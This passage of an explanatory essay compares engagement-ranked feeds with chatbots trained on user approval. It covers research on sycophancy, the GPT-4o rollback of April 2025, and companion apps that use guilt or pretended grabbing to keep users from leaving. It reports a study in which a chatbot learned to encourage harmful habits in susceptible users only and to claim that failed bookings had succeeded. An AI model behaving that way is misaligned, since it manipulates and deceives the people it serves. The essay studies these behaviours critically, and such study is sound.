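More participants wouldn't solve this. Twitter randomly kept 1% of all its users on a chronological feed for years, as Wang and colleagues mention, but those users were still reading posts written for the other 99%.

The effect these experiments miss could also be a benefit. A ranked feed can bring an audience to someone who repairs clocks in a small town and might never have made clips without it. A person who switches to a chronological feed during a trial can still enjoy work that exists only because other people's feeds are ranked.

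Researchers could measure more of these effects by changing the feeds of whole communities, such as everyone at some colleges and nobody at others. Writers whose readers all lived in one of the changed communities would then have a reason to adapt. Such an experiment would need a company's cooperation, and it would still miss some of the effect because many posts come from accounts with readers all over the world.

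The trials are also short. One of the researchers behind the X trial told PsyPost (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026) that people have used ranked feeds for years, while researchers can rarely observe them for more than a couple of weeks. A null result after seven weeks is little evidence about the effects on somebody who joined at 14 and is now 30. Ranking has influenced that person's choice of friends, the accounts they follow and their habits, and they will keep most of these when a trial switches it off.

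### Anger and shallowness

Anger is much easier to study than shallowness. Software can label an angry post in a fraction of a second, and readers agree fairly well about which posts are angry. But whether a post was worth reading depends on the reader, and sometimes on what happens later.

Suppose the nurse reads a colleague's furious account of an understaffed ward. She is angry for the rest of the evening, but glad to know about the shortage, and she raises it with her union. By the measures in these trials, the post expressed anger, made her feel worse and may have lowered her opinion of whoever runs the hospital. But she valued it on reflection, so it was not shallow. The stranger's complaint about nurses could get the same scores and be worth nothing to her.

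Milli and colleagues came closest to measuring reflective value when they asked people whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones they had just read. Participants gave lower ratings to the political tweets the ranker chose, which is the best direct evidence here that ranking by engagement can favour posts people would rather not see. But they rated each tweet just after reading it, with little time to reflect. Some may also have meant that they wanted less politics on Twitter, however good it was.

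Counting angry posts also misses shallow posts that are pleasant. Entertainment accounts supplied about half of X's ranked feed in 2023, and none of these trials measured whether people were later glad they had spent time on those posts. Researchers could use an extension to show people a few posts from the previous week, some picked by the ranker and some from a chronological feed, and ask which they remembered and which they would have been sorry to miss.

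## Chatbots trained on user approval

A chatbot can write a reply for one person, whereas a feed can only show what somebody has already posted. If a nurse wants to hear that she was right to shout at a colleague over a missed handover, a feed has to find a post about a similar quarrel. A chatbot can tell her she was right and mention the handover, the colleague and the eleven hours she had been on shift. If she still seems doubtful, its next reply can argue the point differently.

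A clip needs a large audience to be worth making, whereas a chatbot's reply costs very little and has to please only one reader. Because nobody else sees the reply, nobody who knows the colleague can object to it, and the chatbot has only the nurse's account of what happened.

### From ratings to replies

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Companies therefore train it further on human judgements, using a recipe that OpenAI popularised in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

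1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Engineers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the engineers adjust it until the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is close to 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.
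3. The chatbot writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model lets a company score millions of answers without paying anyone to read them. It also makes predicted approval the target of training, which tends to make it a less reliable measure of what users actually approve of (Goodhart's law).

A preference for agreement can enter at the first step, when raters compare answers. If they choose the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time when the answers are otherwise equally good, the reward model learns to score the agreeable answer about 0.2 points higher. Engineers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from the model they began with, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β). If the original model agreed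 half the time, the trained one agrees 88% of the time when β is 0.1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.05. A slight preference among raters can therefore produce a chatbot that nearly always agrees, unless something else in the score penalises agreement.

This tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice is called *sycophancy*. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, investigated its source. It analysed people's choices between pairs of answers and found that matching the user's stated beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

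### Approval, thumbs and time

A company can reward a chatbot for a paid rater's approval, for a user's thumbs-up, or for how long people use it and how often they return. These targets favour different answers, though critics often treat them as one.

A paid rater usually judges an answer to somebody else's question, often with written instructions, and isn't trying to win an argument of their own. A user who presses thumbs-up is judging an answer about her own life, seconds after reading it. Time spent and return visits don't involve any judgement of the answer. If a nurse asks whether she can halve a certain tablet and gets a correct one-line answer, a rater would probably approve. The nurse might not bother to rate it, and the exchange would count as a failure if success were measured by conversation length.

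Chai, an app where people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters, openly optimised for time spent and return visits. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on users' behaviour. One predicted whether a reply would keep the user talking. The chatbot wrote four replies to every message, and the software sent the one with the highest score. The best version lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

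The team also compared three reward models for thirty days, each on a separate group of new users. This table shows the changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

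The model trained only to keep people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' point that a platform learns more by counting visits as well as measuring their length. Another target was explicit ratings. Users gave the top mark to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to earn top marks had no clear effect on conversation length.

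Chai ran these tests on its own app, and the paper still has a placeholder "X" where some of the results should be. The team assumed that people who talk for longer and come back are enjoying themselves, and did not ask them whether they were glad they had spent the time.

### Finding the users who can be swayed

Paid raters offer some protection against manipulation, because the chatbot generally has no information about who will judge its answer and can learn only what works on raters in general. A user, however, reveals a great deal about herself in the conversation she rates, and the chatbot could use that information to influence her rating.

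In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to report that the booking had gone through. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had started with ordinary safety training.

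The team then changed the first setting so that only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from details of their background and gave them that encouragement, while it gave everyone else sensible advice.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 users are susceptible. Sensible advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible users, while harmful encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible users.

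| Policy | Thumbs-up from 980 ordinary users | Thumbs-up from 20 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 784 | 4 | 788 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Encouraging everyone would greatly lower the chatbot's score, but telling the two groups apart gains it 14 approvals without losing any. A company that looked at average behaviour would hardly notice the difference. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reliably detect the trained models either.

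Fixes worked only partly. Mixing conventional safety data into the training had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations helped more. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began steering people away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

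Williams and colleagues wrote the rules for how their simulated users gave feedback, and they concede that some of the settings are unrealistic. The experiment shows what chatbots can learn from this kind of training if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how common those users are.

Later evidence from real users supports part of the assumption. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers at Anthropic used software to examine about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for signs that the exchange might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to others. Approval fell below the usual rate when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement, but not when they had come to believe something false.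 A thumbs-up can therefore reward advice that users later regret or never realise was harmful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months after Williams and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon found that the chatbot praised poor ideas and endorsed rash decisions. OpenAI later acknowledged that the chatbot had also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions.

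In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

According to that account, OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

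Suppose a chatbot's primary training signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. Training on the primary signal alone favours the honest answer by 0.3 points. Averaging the two signals favours the flattering answer by 0.05 points, even though the primary signal still rewards honesty.

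OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model appeared to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

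In November 2025, the *New York Times*, citing four employees, reported that people in the test had been more likely to come back daily to the new version. Return visits were therefore misleading in the same way as users' ratings.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. To limit the damage, it changed the *system prompt* that night, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

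OpenAI then said it would treat problems with personality and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It said it would also give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how a company measures satisfaction, since people may keep returning to a chatbot because it flatters them.

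The company called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it has not published a test that removes one change at a time. The thumbs signal is a likely cause, but how much it contributed is unknown.

### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is at fault in a dispute. The forum had judged against the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

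Those models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which companies have since replaced, so the percentages apply to an earlier generation. The experiments on people should stay relevant for longer. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a model over eight rounds of live chat. Half had a model that endorsed their behaviour, and half had one that disapproved of it.

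People who got the endorsement rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply, and the effect on willingness to make amends was two to three times as large. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read endorsing ones.

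Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the endorsing model more and said they were more likely to return to it. Some described it as objective or fair. Training a chatbot on these ratings would produce more of the advice that made people less willing to apologise.

No group received a neutral reply, so the results can't separate the effect of being flattered from the effect of being told off. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took attempts at neutrality as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel sure of themselves. The study also measured what people intended to do the same day, not whether they made up with anyone.

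One result helps to separate flattery from support. In one of the imagined disputes, some replies were warm and others machine-like. Warmth had no detectable effect on people's judgement of the quarrel, whereas endorsement had a large one. A chatbot can tell the nurse that she sounds exhausted and that anyone would be upset after such a shift, without telling her that she was right to shout. Praise is flattery if the chatbot would give it whatever the facts were, for example even if the nurse had caused the missed handover herself.

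Users can value a chatbot's warmth for good reasons. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model, GPT-5, in August 2025, and so many people objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Some had presumably enjoyed the flattery, but others missed a familiar and encouraging tone.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps sell conversation, so their makers have a more direct interest in prolonging it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) reason that this interest should be easiest to see when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each app and read the replies.

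On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The tactics included complaining that the user was leaving too soon, pleading loneliness and describing grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support wellbeing, used no such tactics.

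This doesn't prove that anyone designed the replies to keep users from leaving. The companions on several of these apps are fictional characters, and clinging lovers are common in fiction. Chai, whose engineers had once trained a chatbot for longer conversations, had the lowest rate of the five apps that gave such replies. But a company can notice these replies and remove them, and five of the six had left them in.

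In an experiment, 1,161 adults each chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and chose a farewell. They could then stop or continue for up to ten more minutes. When the chatbot replied with a polite goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. When it wrote "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. They stayed for 42 seconds when it pleaded with them and 63 seconds when it pretended to grab them.

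Hinting at something left unsaid kept people talking out of curiosity, while the cruder tactics made them angry, so they sent more messages to object. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. Among a sample of those who replied, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening. These are clear cases of engagement that people didn't want, although they lost only a minute or so and were being paid to take part.

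In a separate survey, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the replies and asked whether they would stop using such an app. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the grab, 70 after the pleading and 43 after the hint. The hint, which held people longest, therefore had no detectable effect in making them more likely to say they would leave. An A/B test that tracked both extra messages and lost users would lead a company to drop the pleading and keep the hint.

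### Loneliness and dependence

The case for companions is that many people are lonely, talking helps, and a companion is available when nobody else is. In an earlier paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and other colleagues found that a session with a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit. In one of their studies, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week and tended to feel less lonely after each session.

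Someone could feel relief after a session and still have fewer friends a year later. In the largest early trial to look beyond a week, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

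On average, participants ended the trial very slightly less lonely, but they also socialised very slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays.

The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small and did not follow a simple pattern. For the same amount of use, people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. These comparisons are less reliable because the voices also led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for time spent partly undoes the random assignment.

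The finding that drew most attention was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk. Somebody whose marriage broke down in the second week would probably have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, whatever the chatbot did. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, so the finding is weak evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours.

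A better test would randomly select some people to have limited time with the chatbot, or include a group with no chatbot. Current evidence supports short-term relief fairly well, but doesn't show whether heavy use causes loneliness or results from it.

### What companies say they optimise

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It said it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a better measure than minutes for a tool that should save time, but they still measure engagement. Both the GPT-4o test and the responses of Cheng and colleagues' participants suggest that flattery can increase them.

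Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, says Claude should not flatter people or encourage reliance they would not endorse on reflection. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. This comes close to making what people value on reflection the objective, though Anthropic still needs a way to measure it.

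Companies now test for sycophancy, and the early results were encouraging. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5% for an earlier model. In December 2025, Anthropic said its latest models scored 70% to 85% lower than one it had released that summer on its tests of sycophancy and of encouraging delusions. Each company wrote its own test, so the figures can't be compared. Williams and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution, because a model can do well on a general test and still treat a small group of users badly.

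Commercial pressure remains. The *New York Times* reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

Advertising adds to that pressure. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for American adults on the free version and a cheap subscription. It promised not to let adverts influence answers or to optimise for time spent. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would carry no adverts, partly because they would give the company a reason to maximise how long people stayed and how often they returned. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant in most countries to help choose the posts and adverts they see in its other apps.

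Adverts can make extra messages profitable. If a reply costs 0.2 cents to produce and a free user sees no adverts, each further message loses the company 0.2 cents, so it has some reason to resolve the user's request quickly. If one reply in twenty carries an advert that earns 5 cents, the average reply brings in 0.25 cents, and each further message makes an average profit of 0.05 cents.

Companion apps provide only weak evidence that optimising for engagement makes chatbots more manipulative. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit, the three apps with adverts responded manipulatively to an average of 43% of users' goodbyes, compared with 29% for the two commercial apps without adverts. But Chai, which carried adverts, had the lowest rate of the five.

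If a company chooses which version of a model to release by comparing revenue in A/B tests, its chatbot could drift towards longer conversations even if the company keeps a promise that no advertiser influences an answer.

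## Ranking by something other than engagement

A company can keep its feed's ranking system but change which posts score highly. Each post's score is a weighted sum, so engineers can add a term for how satisfied a viewer is likely to be, or lower the scores of posts that fail a quality test. Most large platforms already do some of this. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where 18 people from technology companies and research institutes compared what they knew. Five of the seven platforms represented were already using surveys about individual posts.

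### Asking people about a post

YouTube asks some viewers what they thought of a video, and Facebook has asked people whether a post was worth their time. Too few people answer for a company to rank posts by the answers alone, so engineers train a model on those answers to predict what any user would say about any post, much as other models predict likes.

In the earlier example with Facebook's 2018 weights, the pharmacist's post scored 0.30 and the stranger's complaint about nurses scored 0.83. Suppose the ranker also predicts whether the nurse would say each post was worth her time, and gives this prediction a weight of 2.

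| Post | Engagement score | Chance of "worth my time" | Points | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 0.30 | 60% | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Stranger | 0.83 | 20% | 0.40 | 1.23 |

The pharmacist now comes first. A weight of 1 would have left the stranger ahead, by 1.03 to 0.90.

Real predictions are rarely so far apart. One platform at the workshop said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If 40% of answers are favourable, most predictions from a well-calibrated model with that correlation will fall between 30% and 50%. The model might predict 45% for the pharmacist and 35% for the stranger, and the weight would then have to exceed 5 to change their order.

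Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. A small model predicts the answers, and the ranker modestly boosts videos with high predicted ratings and demotes those with low ones. Only 48% of the videos that Meta's older rule identified as matching someone's interests did so. The new model raised this to 63%. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also says people saw more niche videos, which could benefit enthusiasts, judging by Besbes and his co-authors' model.

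The better ratings are weak evidence that people were better off, because Meta had trained the model on the same question. A video can also match someone's interests without being valuable to them. The nurse, for example, could truthfully say that a video attacking her profession matches her interests.

Pinterest has users rate images and trains a model on the ratings to predict visual quality, according to thenote.app's *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*. That may help filter out ugly clickbait, but people can still waste time on beautiful pictures.

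### Who answers, and to what question

Kuaishou, the Chinese video app, shows a survey on about 0.5% of views, and people respond to fewer than 2% of the surveys, so it gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's engineers give these answers their own part of the model so that the far more plentiful data on behaviour doesn't outweigh them.

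The survey appears only after a viewer has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses those who leave in disgust straight away. Li and colleagues checked the answers against behaviour and found that satisfied viewers also responded more actively than usual. This is somewhat reassuring, but Kuaishou would have no reason to collect the answers if they always agreed with behaviour.

People who answer a survey may also differ from people who don't. Suppose a video satisfies half its viewers, and 3% of the satisfied viewers answer but only 1% of the others do. Three-quarters of the answers will be favourable. Companies can give more weight to answers from groups that seldom reply, such as infrequent users. This doesn't help if satisfied people answer more often than dissatisfied people of the same age who use the app just as much.

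The wording of a question also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post made someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also said that most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by making most of the answer options compliments, ranging from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

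### Quality and long-term use

A *quality signal* is a score for the post itself, regardless of who sees it. Paid raters might judge how informative an article is, or software might estimate whether a headline is clickbait. Many workshop participants had found that higher-quality posts tended to get less engagement, so a company that promotes them can expect to lose some engagement at first.

Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments at two companies in which the early effect on engagement later reversed. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that its software classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the opposite in an experiment known from leaked internal documents and a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz. It stopped using some quality terms, including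 those against clickbait, to rank the feeds of randomly chosen users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, a typical pre-release test lasts only one or two weeks. In both cases, such a test would probably have favoured the feed with more clickbait.

These results support using *retention*, whether people keep coming back, as a target. But retention is measured too late to guide the choice of a single post, so engineers look for early signs of it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examines which actions on Pinterest predict return visits. After the analysis accounted for how many posts people saw, saving a post still predicted return, while clicking on one became a sign that they were less likely to return.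 These are only correlations. Someone planning a new kitchen may save pictures and come back because of the kitchen, regardless of how posts are ranked.

Another approach is to ask people directly. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta survey that asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. A model using behavioural data could predict with 78% accuracy whether someone would return the next day. Adding the person's survey answer raised the accuracy to 83%. Adding an answer about whether the video was worth their time made no significant difference.

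If a company cared only about whether people returned the next day, these results would give it no reason to ask whether its videos were worth watching. "Worth your time" might still predict whether people return over a year, but the study did not test that.

Meta then trained a model to predict the answers about returning. The ranker boosted videos with a predicted chance of a favourable answer above 76%, demoted those below 38% and left other videos' scores unchanged. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. "Not interested" responses fell by 2.6%, and reported content fell by 1.4%. The change therefore did more to remove videos people disliked than to bring people back.

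Return visits are still a form of engagement, and habit can sustain them as well as satisfaction can.

A company could instead try to improve how people feel about the app or their lives, but ranking changes rarely affect people's survey answers about these feelings enough to measure. After the 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions", Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in wellbeing between users who had the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it.

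### Inferring value from many signals

Survey answers are informative but scarce, so a *latent-value model* combines them with clicks, which are plentiful but more ambiguous. The model treats a post's value as something that can't be observed directly but makes some actions more likely than others, and it infers that value from the actions users take.

Suppose the nurse values half of the clips she sees. Surveys indicate that people finish 60% of the clips they value and 40% of the others. They share 4% of the clips they value and 1% of the others, and they comment on 2% of both. Finishing a clip then multiplies the odds that she valued it by 1.5, sharing multiplies them by 4 and commenting leaves them unchanged. If she finishes and shares a clip, there is an 86% chance that she valued it. If she finishes it and comments, the chance is 60%, the same as if she had only finished it. (This assumes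 that the actions are otherwise unrelated, and ignores what she didn't do.)

Milli and colleagues proposed a model of this kind in 2020 and applied it to data from millions of Twitter users. Engineers need to know or assume how just one signal relates to value. They might assume, for example, that people don't value a post if they ask to see fewer like it. The model can then estimate how the other signals relate to value.

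*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version for YouTube Shorts. It first predicts what someone would do based only on the video's length, the person's usual habits and the current session. If people typically watch nine seconds of a ten-second clip and 20 seconds of a one-minute clip, then watching nine seconds of the short clip is no sign of interest, but watching 30 seconds of the long one is.

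The model sorts what remains into three parts: how much the person watches, how readily they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. The ranking score leaves out the second part because an active response may be hostile. In A/B tests, the new model raised one of YouTube's main measures of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, with no significant change in the other measures the company monitors for harm.

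A ranker like this would not promote the stranger's clip just because the nurse was likely to reply to it. But it still rewards watching, and it measures positive responses through signals such as likes, dislikes and surveys about single videos, so someone who enjoyed each of sixty gossip clips but regretted the evening the next morning would still count as satisfied.

### Approval from both sides

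*Bridging-based ranking* favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of left-wing readers and 10% of right-wing readers approve of a post attacking a politician, while 45% of each group approve of a report on hospital waiting times. Ranking by average approval puts the attack first, by 50% to 45%. Ranking by the lower of each post's two figures puts the report first, by 45% to 10%.

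X uses a version of this idea to choose which user-written corrections to show beneath posts. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience were of much higher quality than those that drew responses from only one side.

A post can win approval from both sides without being deep or true. A picture of a dog would do well, and so might the stranger's complaint, since people on the left and right could share a grievance against nurses. An accurate report that one side hates would do badly. People could also set up accounts and pretend to belong to the other side.

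Jason William Burton and colleagues compared bridging with other ways of ranking posts in an experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics before and after reading feeds of three posts.

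The researchers chose posts for the feeds in five ways: at random, by total engagement, by approval from the reader's own side, by approval from both sides, or by how much the posts were likely to improve the group's accuracy. Feeds based on approval from the reader's own side led to the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated them as more insightful. Feeds based on approval from both sides increased agreement in some cases, and feeds chosen for accuracy led to more accurate factual judgements than random or engagement-based feeds did.

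The experiment used only three argumentative posts, far fewer than people see in an evening of scrolling, and measured beliefs immediately afterwards. The ratings still suggest a problem with satisfaction surveys, because people may be most satisfied with a feed that misinforms them.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers. Three came from a competition for researchers, and the team chose the other two. Participants installed a browser extension that changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. The analysis covers 9,386 people, some of whom kept their ordinary feeds.

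The main outcome was *affective polarisation*, or how much people like their own party and dislike the other. In this table, a negative number means less polarisation.

| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, outrage and similar material | −0.042 |
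| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that software predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 |

Taken together, the rankers reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a random person with an ordinary one about 50.8% of the time. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other fell by 1.5 points, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own party.

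The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that this small change is important. The gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the rankers undid about two and a half years of growth. The paper also predicts a larger effect if a whole platform adopted such a ranker, because the extension did not work on phones and writers had no reason to adapt to it. Both arguments are plausible, but the trial could not test them, and writers might learn to sound compassionate without becoming any fairer.

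The result is also statistically fragile. The team specified ten main outcomes in advance. If none of them had changed, and they were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. All five estimates for polarisation pointed the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because every ranker was compared with the same control group. The best additional support comes from Piccardi and colleagues' ten-day trial, which produced a change of about 2 points.

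The trial is therefore moderate evidence that ranking can slightly affect how people feel about their opponents. It found no significant effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

Active use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. The rise on X shows that a company's own ranker may not be the best even at holding attention. But the falls on the other two sites don't fit the claim that polarisation can be reduced without reducing engagement. The extension could not detect whether people had moved to their phones.

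People also reported worse experiences on the sites, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News, which had the largest estimated effect on polarisation, worsened experiences by 0.068. The team suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant, or that the rankers needed more testing with users. The ranker Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had almost the same effect on polarisation without significantly worsening people's experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

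None of these rankers directly optimised for reflective value. A reader could become less hostile to the other party and still waste as much time as before.

### Giving users control

Companies could instead let people say what they want to see. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a more expressive control, in which people use sliders to raise or lower posts that express particular values. But the system reorders only posts that X's ranker has already selected, so posts with low predicted engagement are already missing.

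In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to make such choices easier by raising them while people watch. If someone watches several clips of video games and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest a preference for avoiding such clips. It then removes matching clips from YouTube Shorts and inserts others that the person wants. It also imitates the behaviour of someone with those preferences so that YouTube's ranker adapts.

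For ten days, the researchers compared Compass with a version that left people to set and apply their preferences themselves. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, and the other group 0.14 times. Videos that people wanted made up 49% of Compass users' feeds and 59% of their viewing time, compared with 20% and 21% in the other group.

Only 15 people took part, and the 0.14 is what a single refinement among seven people would produce. With groups this small, a few enthusiastic users could account for much of the difference. Compass also put wanted videos in the feed itself, so an increase in their number was to be expected. The study is better evidence that people will answer occasional questions while scrolling than that they will be happier with their feeds in a year.

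Users can also try to train a feed by ignoring some of its recommendations. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Ali Shirali works out when this succeeds. In the model, a person's reflective self decides whether to start watching something, but their impulsive self decides how long to continue. The algorithm has rough information about how different kinds of people behave, and it recommends whatever is predicted to keep this person watching longest.

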